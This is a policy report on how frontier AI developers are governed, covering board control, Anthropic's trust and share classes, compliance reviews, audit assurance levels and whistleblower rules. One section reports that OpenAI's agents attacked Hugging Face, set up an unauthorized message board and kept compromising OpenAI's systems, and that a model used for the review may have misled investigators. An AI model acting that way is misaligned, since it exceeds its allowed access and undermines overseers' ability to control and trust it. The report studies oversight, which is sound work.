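A nonprofit parent has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose. They may let the business lose money, or even fail, if the purpose requires it. The state attorney general can sue them if they neglect the purpose. This form has a practical weakness because the subsidiary employs the staff, signs the contracts and raises the money. The parent may have full legal control of the business, but employees and investors can still leave.

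A trust can hold shares whose only function is to elect directors. The trustees do not run the company, and the directors they elect owe their duties to the company rather than to the trust. If the trustees object to a release, they have to persuade the directors to stop it or replace them with directors who will, and the release may happen before they succeed.

### Who controls five leading developers

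The table draws on the companies' charters, securities filings and safety frameworks, and on OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general.

| Company | Legal form | Who elects the directors | Board committee for safety | Who can halt a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | The foundation | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Management or the committee |
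| Anthropic | Listed public benefit corporation | A trust elects four of seven; the founders' special share decides the other three | Safety and risk committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2024 version of its policy |
| Google DeepMind | Division of Alphabet, a listed ordinary corporation | Alphabet's shareholders; its two founders hold about half the votes | Audit committee oversees risk in general | Internal councils approve safety plans; whether they can overrule the chief executive is not public |
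| Meta | Listed ordinary corporation | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes | Audit committee oversees risk in general | A "leadership team"; its members are not public |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed ordinary corporation | SpaceX's shareholders, with power concentrated in Musk | Promised under the White House accord | Management; any separate veto is not public |

The other four companies have also promised a board committee under the accord. At all five companies, the board can overrule everyone listed in the table's last column, except OpenAI's committee, which belongs to the foundation.

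Google DeepMind has no separate board with power over its releases, so the directors who ultimately oversee some of the most capable AI models also oversee a search engine and an advertising business. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, its founders spent years trying to negotiate a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported.

Regulators can require an independent board committee even at a company that one person controls. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, settled a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission by paying $5 billion and creating an independent privacy committee of its board. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, and only a supermajority of the board can remove them. The order concerns privacy, but the same design would also suit a committee overseeing dangerous AI capabilities.

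### OpenAI's board and the chief executive it dismissed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, with the nonprofit's board in control. In November 2023 this board had six members. Three worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, board chairman Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

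On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. Investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to him and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer. Sutskever signed too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

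Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, and no court overturned their decision. They lost because they could not run the company without its staff and had given staff and investors no reason to support them.

The evidence does not clearly support the common description of Altman's dismissal and reinstatement as a defeat of safety by commerce. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the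 company's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI did not publish the full review, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a board that cannot rely on what it hears about safety processes has a serious governance problem even if it has no objection to a particular product.

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with its CEO, Sam Altman, as a member. That September, the company removed him and gave the committee the power to delay a release. The board could still have abolished the committee by a vote.

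In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the company. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. In October 2025, the for-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a stake of about 26%. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection and California's signed a memorandum of understanding, both subject to conditions.

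The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee, now part of the Foundation, can require safeguards, including halting a model's release. Its chair, machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings and see its papers. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

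As written, the rule about safety questions is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance interests, but its effect depends on who decides whether a question is about safety. If management presents a release as a commercial decision about timing, directors might never apply the rule.

The Foundation's independence from the company is also limited. When the company restructured, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were supervising their own decisions. The conditions required only two directors, including Kolter, to sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and allowed a year to arrange this.

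The conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken the committee quietly, because two officials with power over charities would hear of the change and could go to court. But the officials could agree to change the conditions. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask them to do so.

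### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic, they serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the revised share prospectus provides for five trustees, with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the chair as Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader.

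The trust gained the right to elect directors in stages. Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed it, dates its first board majority to 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), one of the trust's four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors whom the trust had chosen and three whom it had not. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so he would have had the deciding vote if the board had split along those lines over a release in the summer of 2026.

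The public offering added a second centre of control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Anthropic has five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. The trust holds a single Class T share, which elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Public investors hold Class A shares with one vote each, and issuing more of these shares does not dilute the founders' majority.

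A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) explains that if they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shares. The seven founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, in nearly equal parts, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Four founders with under 6% of the company between them can therefore outvote all the other shareholders combined. This concentrates control, but Amodei still needs the agreement of at least three other founders, while Zuckerberg needs nobody's at Meta.

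The trust's power over management is indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus gives the trust no power to dismiss the chief executive, and Popular AI notes that the filing denies it authority over strategy or daily management. But a board majority can dismiss the chief executive, and the trust can replace the directors who make up that majority. To do so, the trust would need people willing to serve as directors and enough information to know that it should act. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

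The security of the trust's own powers is harder to judge, because public documents did not show whether the trust could be overruled, or by whom. When Anthropic announced the trust, it disclosed that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the thresholds. In October 2026 loops found no such mechanism in the certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Another unpublished contract, the voting agreement, might have restricted whom the trust could appoint.

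The registration statement of 26 October revealed considerably more. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, concludes from it that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on certain special matters through Class E shares, which carry no financial rights and are allotted almost entirely in proportion to the stock that employees have pledged to charity. If this reading is right, Anthropic has in effect given a formal vote to the same kind of coalition of leaders and staff that reversed the OpenAI board's decision in 2023.

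Some override is reasonable, because trustees who choose their own successors answer to nobody, and a trust that strayed from its purpose could otherwise damage the company indefinitely. Tying employees' votes to charitable pledges should also weaken their financial motive to favour growth. But the founders lead the company that the trust is supposed to check. Requiring consent from someone outside the company, much as OpenAI must notify the attorneys general of changes, would offer better protection in a dispute between safety and growth.

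Once most of the founders have left, their special share disappears and the board divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to take over the company. The Standard adds that even if someone who didn't share Anthropic's mission obtained the trust's share, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. thezvi expects the trust to become the dominant power at that stage but regards it as a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

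The filing also revealed financial pressures that might affect a decision to pause. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the payments due within 12 months. It also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could survive a short halt in sales but not a long one. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Safety frameworks do not normally include such information, though it helps show whether a board can afford to refuse a release.

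### What securities law makes companies reveal

Anthropic published these facts because US law required it to do so before selling shares to the public. It submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, as it announced at the time. Regulators can review such a draft but the public cannot, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. The public could read a version 24 days before trading began on 19 November. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft a week after Anthropic, but said it might wait because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI makes move to go public one week after rival Anthropic*. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, listed in June. The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's offering concentrated power with Musk.

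A listed US company must name its directors, describe their recent careers and explain what qualifies them for the board. It must identify the directors it considers independent and disclose dealings of more than $120,000 in which a director or a close relative has a material interest. It must also describe the board's role in overseeing risk and name any director who attended fewer than three-quarters of the meetings.

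Nasdaq's standard for director independence concerns a director's ties to the company and does not require any knowledge of AI. A director is not independent if the company has employed them in the past three years, or has paid them more than $120,000 in any 12 months of that period, excluding fees for board service. The board must also conclude that no other relationship would interfere with the director's judgement.

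Nasdaq normally requires a majority of independent directors and independent oversight of nominations and executive pay. It exempts "controlled companies", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The trust is meant to make the board more independent, but The Standard reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance.

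An existing disclosure rule could be particularly useful for safety. If a director of a listed US company resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, the company must disclose the disagreement within four business days and publish any letter the director wrote about it. When Kreps left Anthropic's board in May, the company was still private, and loops could only presume that he had a conflict of interest. If a director resigned today over a model's release, Anthropic would have to disclose the disagreement. The rule does not cover the trustees, and it would not normally cover a head of safety.

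False statements in a registration statement can also cost far more than false statements under SB 53. Investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them, and directors are personally liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. Damages cannot exceed the price at which the company sold the shares, but Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. However, the false statement must matter to investors, who lose nothing from a risk that falls entirely on other people. Companies also protect themselves with long lists of warnings. Anthropic warns that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, without saying what would make its directors do so.

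Some proposals would extend these rules to AI. In December 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee its deployment and report its material effects on their business. The proposal covers listed companies in general, most of which buy AI rather than build it. A frontier developer could satisfy it without disclosing who has the authority to block a model's release.

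The SEC's cybersecurity rules are a partial precedent. In 2022 the SEC proposed that companies disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise. The final 2023 rules dropped this requirement but made companies describe how their boards oversee cyber risk and what relevant expertise their managers have. A similar rule could require frontier developers to disclose which committee receives the results of dangerous-capability tests, who presents them and whether the committee can stop a release. Investors have some interest in this information. In 2024, shareholder proposals for a report on the use of AI won about 38% of the vote at Apple and 43% at Netflix. At Anthropic, such a proposal would fail without the founders' support even if every public shareholder voted for it.

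### Whether independent directors changed companies

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led to a requirement that audit committees consist entirely of independent directors. In 2003, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq adopted rules requiring an independent majority on most boards. Many companies already had one, so economists could compare companies that had to change their boards with companies that did not. That comparison gives better evidence than comparing companies that chose different boards for their own reasons.

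*CEO Compensation and Board Structure* (Vidhi Chhaochharia and Yaniv Grinstein, 2009) estimated that chief executives' pay fell 17% more at companies that had to add independent directors than at those that already complied. *CEO Compensation and Board Structure Revisited* (Katherine Guthrie, Jan Sokolowsky and Kam-Ming Wan, 2012) found that two outliers among 865 companies accounted for 74% of that estimate, leaving an effect of about 4%. It also found that requiring an independent pay committee raised pay.

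*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), by Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguz Ozbas, helps explain why the average effect might be small. They measured how hard each company was for an outsider to understand, using the number of financial analysts who followed it and the size and spread of the analysts' forecasting errors. Adding outside directors improved performance at companies where information was easy to obtain and worsened it at companies where information was hard to obtain.

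In *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (2015), Suman Banerjee, Mark Humphery-Jenner and Vikram Nanda identified overconfident chief executives partly by their reluctance to cash in valuable stock options. After the new rules, these executives invested less and took fewer risks, and their companies performed better. Overconfident executives whose companies had already complied did not change in this way. An AI company led by someone too sure of its safeguards might benefit similarly.

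All of this evidence concerns pay, profits, share prices and financial risk. Better-informed directors might make a company more profitable without making it safer for anyone else. The result on information probably applies best to safety, because it concerns what directors can understand rather than what they want. Frontier AI developers are surely among the hardest companies for outsiders to understand, and Duchin and colleagues' findings suggest that adding independent directors to their boards could do little good unless those directors had their own sources of information.

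### What a director needs in order to refuse

Enron's board shows how little formal independence and expertise may achieve. Most of its directors were outsiders, and an accounting professor chaired the audit committee. Yet the board waived the company's code of conduct so that the chief financial officer could run partnerships that did business with Enron. The directors did not understand, or did not ask, what the partnerships were for.

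In 2023, OpenAI's directors had the votes to act and were willing to use them, but they lacked reliable information, according to Toner, and could not withstand pressure from staff and investors. The present Safety and Security Committee should be better informed, given Kolter's expertise and his access to board papers. It is as uncertain as it was in 2023 whether its members could withstand pressure from employees, though they could now cite conditions agreed with two attorneys general.

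At the time of Anthropic's filing, its safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, neither of whom is an AI researcher. Narasimhan's background may still be useful, because drug companies cannot sell a product until a regulator has accepted the evidence that it is safe, and he will have seen promising products fail on that evidence. But a committee without technical expertise depends heavily on whoever explains the test results to it. If that person reports to the chief executive, the committee may hear of a dangerous result only after management has decided how to present it.

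Even if a law made companies disclose such a committee's expertise, reporting lines and powers, outsiders would struggle to find out whether it had ever used those powers. One way to find out is through Delaware's inspection law, which lets shareholders demand board minutes and papers if they have a proper purpose, such as a credible suspicion of wrongdoing. The shareholder who sued Blue Bell's directors used such records to argue that the board had not regularly discussed food safety. Anyone who buys a share in Anthropic can now make the same kind of demand, though the company may insist that they keep the records confidential.

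## Independent checks: auditors, evaluators, whistleblowers and regulators

A shareholder who obtains a company's board minutes learns what the board recorded, which may differ from what staff did. To find out what staff did, someone has to read internal records and question people. Outside reviewers need the company's consent to do this unless a law requires an audit, but employees and regulators can do some of it without consent.

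### Checking whether a company kept its own rules

A compliance review is an outside assessment of whether a company followed its own safety framework. It differs from testing a model, since a model can pass every test even if the company ignores its own procedures. An evaluator testing a model might check whether it can help a novice make a dangerous virus, which requires access to the model. A compliance reviewer checks whether staff ran that test before the release, who saw the result and whether the promised safeguards were in place.

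*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes how an outside reviewer could check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The paper treats this as separate from whether the framework, if followed, would keep risks acceptable. A compliance reviewer therefore doesn't have to judge how much risk is too much, but a company with a weak framework can pass. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commissioning such reviews when the paper came out.

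The paper compares six kinds of firm that could conduct a compliance review. The "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience with compliance and confidential material but know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models but had never conducted a compliance review. Consulting firms, the category that includes Anthropic's partner Accenture, rate low on both compliance experience and knowledge of frontier AI. For a thorough review, Homewood and colleagues suggest that an accounting firm lead and hire technical specialists.

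The reviewers could draw on four tiers of evidence. The first shows how the company intends to govern itself, and includes organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements from management. The second includes internal reports, approval emails and descriptions of procedures. The third, staff interviews and internal messages, shows how those procedures work in practice. The fourth is technical evidence, such as system logs and test results, which can confirm or contradict what people say. Each further tier gives the reviewers more confidence but costs more and exposes more secrets.

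Reviewers would interview senior executives, the people who run particular processes and ordinary staff. They might also sit in on meetings or follow one workflow from start to finish. Interviews can reveal objections that nobody wrote down. But employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement or would profit from the release. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys and private interviews, which should make employees less afraid to speak but do little to persuade those with a financial reason to stay quiet.

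Before any of these checks, someone has to turn the framework into questions with definite answers. For example, one aim is to keep a model's safety case (the structured argument that it is safe enough) accurate after release. The paper breaks this aim into five yes-or-no indicators, including whether the company has designated two people to monitor the safety case and whether it reviews threats every quarter. The indicators make a vague promise checkable, but the company or its contractor normally writes them, and the company can truthfully report two designated monitors even if neither does any monitoring.

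A company might publish nothing about the review, a statement that it happened, a summary, or a detailed report with planned repairs. Under the paper's most comprehensive package, the public gets only a summary, while customers and government bodies get a fuller version in confidence. Under its minimal package, an accounting firm reads only the first tier of evidence, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't delay any release to wait for the result. Such a review might well satisfy the White House accord, but outsiders would learn almost nothing from it.

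The case for reviews rests mostly on research from other industries. Homewood and colleagues cite findings that employees work more carefully when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from management. Reviews also require fees and take up the time of lawyers and senior staff. This would burden small developers most, since some of these demands are no lower for a smaller company.

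Leaks are probably the most serious worry, because a reviewer may see security arrangements or trade secrets. The paper cites a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020, but that figure covers third parties in general, not just reviewers. Its main example, the 2019 theft of Capital One's customer data, fits poorly because US prosecutors said the thief, a former Amazon engineer, found the weakness by scanning for misconfigured accounts, not by reviewing anyone's compliance. Companies can limit the danger by tracking which files reviewers open and keeping the most sensitive ones in a supervised room.

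### How many decisions to check

Reviewers cannot read every record of a large company, so they usually check a sample. Suppose a developer makes thousands of small safety decisions a year, such as granting staff access to model weights or closing a monitoring alert, and 5% of them break its rules. A reviewer who checks 30 decisions at random has a probability of 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%, of finding at least one breach.

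If 5% of decisions break the rules, the reviewer needs a sample of 59 for a 95% chance of finding at least one breach, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95^n is below 0.05. If only 1% break the rules, the reviewer needs 299, and a sample of 30 finds a breach only about 26% of the time. A clean sample of 59 is therefore decent evidence that breaches are not common, but it cannot show that there were none.

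The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every breach in the sample. If missing records or evasive answers hide half the breaches, the chance of finding one in a sample of 30 falls from 79% to about 53%. The reviewer also has to choose the sample at random, because the formula doesn't apply if the company picks the 30 decisions.

It makes sense to examine the most important decisions, major releases, in full and sample only the routine ones. If a company makes five major releases a year and breaks its rules in one, a reviewer who checks two at random has only a 40% chance of picking the bad one, and checking all five is quite feasible.

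### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier developers. The proposal covers whole companies, including how they use models internally and make safety decisions, because testing one released model can miss risks that arise elsewhere in the company.

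| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost | Estimated readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model, some internal information, statements from management | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
| 2, moderate | Months; decision records, interviews across teams, samples of logs | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
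| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, staff and decisions as they happen | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections, checks on hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for safety governance. At level 1, auditors mostly rely on the company's own account of how it operates. At level 2, they might repeat some of its internal tests and compare release checklists with what staff say happened. They could then conclude that the company followed its procedure for a given release. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

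The cost and readiness figures are rough guesses, and several contributors work for organisations that could do such audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. But money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The harder problem at levels 3 and 4 is technical, because nobody can yet prove that a company has disclosed all its large training runs.

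Anthropic and OpenAI have brought in outside evaluators since their September pledges, but the evaluations differ in depth. METR's access at Anthropic comes close to level 2. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for level 2, but its assignment is to study covert behaviour by models, a much narrower task than reviewing the company.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR had already worked inside OpenAI that summer. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company invited in three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation as well as its findings, which makes the case unusually useful.

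The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up without permission. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. According to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express, they could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices.

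They could not run the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. The agreement limited them to seven questions about the agents and to events up to 13 July, although the agents continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after that date. It excluded most of what a review of safety governance would cover: whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

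Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, told reporters that the investigation had covered a small part of the events and arguably not the most important part. OpenAI's spokesperson called the collaboration an important precedent for the industry. Both descriptions are reasonable. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR itself had asked for more in July, including for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

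The investigation also shows why random samples are valuable. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board and found that 15 concerned the attack. They could trace only three of the 15 to an agent in their transcripts, and a more detailed search by OpenAI raised this to six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and could trace only a quarter. It invited the investigators back and gave them a much fuller set, covering the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI cooperated well, but without the random sample, it and the investigators might not have noticed how many transcripts were missing.

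Three people could not read transcripts that often ran to millions of words each, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Auditors will often face this problem, because AI agents' records are too long for people to read unaided.

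OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a general account of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version for OpenAI had over 100. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They say they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator who depends on invitations can feel this pressure even when unpaid.

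### Laws and bills on audits

State legislators have repeatedly considered requiring outside checks and then dropped the idea. New York's RAISE Act originally included such a requirement, but it was dropped after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before final passage. Instead, both laws require developers to disclose their use of outside assessors. A Michigan bill would require third-party assessment, but as of June 2026 it was not close to approval.

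Illinois is the exception, as its law requires a yearly audit from 2028 that is in effect a compulsory compliance review. The audit makes more information public than Homewood and colleagues' most comprehensive package would, but the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

California has focused on who may call themselves an auditor. In 2026 it enacted SB 813, which credentials verifiers, and AB 1405. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists California as the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, with a state-recognised framework for AI audits. The version of AB 1405 that legislators debated in 2025 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken complaints about their conduct. Such rules can raise the quality of audits, but a developer can still avoid being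 audited.

The EU's AI Act does not require third-party evaluations either, as CSIS notes. The code of practice, however, calls for its signatories to use independent outside evaluators. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

Members of Congress from both parties have proposed the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pointed to the OpenAI incident as a possible catalyst. Both bills were still proposals in early September 2026, and later that month the White House chose a voluntary accord instead.

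### Who pays, who licenses and against which standard

The accord does not define independence, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that tests safety controls it helped to design. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties, use defined criteria and submit to outside quality reviews. Her company sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from such rules, but the accord does leave the gap she describes.

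The audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who finds fault may lose the client, and an AI auditor has only a handful of potential clients to replace it. An auditor that also sells the company other services has even more to lose. The main counterweight is reputation, since a verdict from an auditor known for leniency is worth little.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the way auditors are paid can matter. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied factories that had to hire their own pollution auditors. Normally, these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a random group of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central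 fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

A similar system for AI could collect a levy from developers and let a public body assign the auditors. But the rechecks in Gujarat worked because a second team could measure the same smokestack. A second team could repeat a test of a model but would find it harder to recheck a judgement about whether a safety officer had real authority. There are also few qualified auditors to assign. Brundage and colleagues ask for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and at level 3 they would bar audited companies from paying their own.

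They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed US companies and can bar them from that work. The government would approve the new body's standards. Companies would work with auditors on standard terms, so that they could not shop around for a favourable auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor.

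Waiting periods would be painful in such a small field. Since working on Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' 2026 report on implementing SB 53, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives developers' reports, and an advisory group member has joined OpenAI. These moves don't suggest misconduct, but they show how quickly the people who design the checks can end up working for the companies or agencies involved.

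Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a more radical approach in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Private regulators could pay for technical talent that agencies struggle to hire, and would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would supervise them and could withdraw the licence of any that failed. Under SB 813, the state would also credential private bodies, but AI companies would not have to buy their services.

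Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring results. That could work for frequent harms such as fraud or biased lending, but it is much less convincing for catastrophes, because a lax regulator and a strict one might both go ten years without a disaster. The government would have to repeat some of the private regulators' checks, and so would need much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to supply.

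Even an independent auditor can check little in a vaguely worded framework. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies replace optional wording with conditional promises, such as stating when they will consult outside experts instead of saying that they may. Auditors could also at least publish a list of the promises that are too vague to check.

### Whistleblowers

Auditors rely on what a company shows them, but an employee may have seen management overrule an objection. SB 53 protects some employees who report a breach of the law or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

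SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover contractors, or an engineer on another team who notices a skipped test. The engineer is probably still partly protected, because California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report suspected violations of any statute to the authorities, and a large developer that ignores its own framework violates SB 53. Neither law gives comparable protection to someone who goes to a journalist.

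Whistleblower protections are common in frontier AI rules, but CSIS found none in New York's act or the Seoul commitments. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act.

Legal protection for whistleblowers may not outweigh their financial reasons to stay silent. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose their vested shares unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the report. Even without such threats, employees who own shares in a company worth a trillion dollars could lose a lot of money if a scandal hurts the share price.

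A reward could make reporting more worthwhile. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. SB 53 offers no reward, and even 30% of its maximum fine would be only $300,000 per violation. Some employees of Anthropic and SpaceX, which are now publicly listed, may therefore gain more by reporting a safety failure to the SEC as a false statement to investors.

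### Powers to demand documents

Regulators can also obtain records that a company would not give an auditor. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its requests for documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code.

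American authorities rely on more general powers. State attorneys general can issue investigative subpoenas, as California's did to OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer detailed questions without suspecting them of wrongdoing. In 2024 it sent such orders to Anthropic, OpenAI and three investors to study their partnerships. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand records just to check that a company is obeying the law. ARI's complaint that enforcement of SB 53 has to start from tips or suspicions is therefore more about practice than legal power. An attorney general's office with thousands of other matters is unlikely to investigate a developer without a reason.

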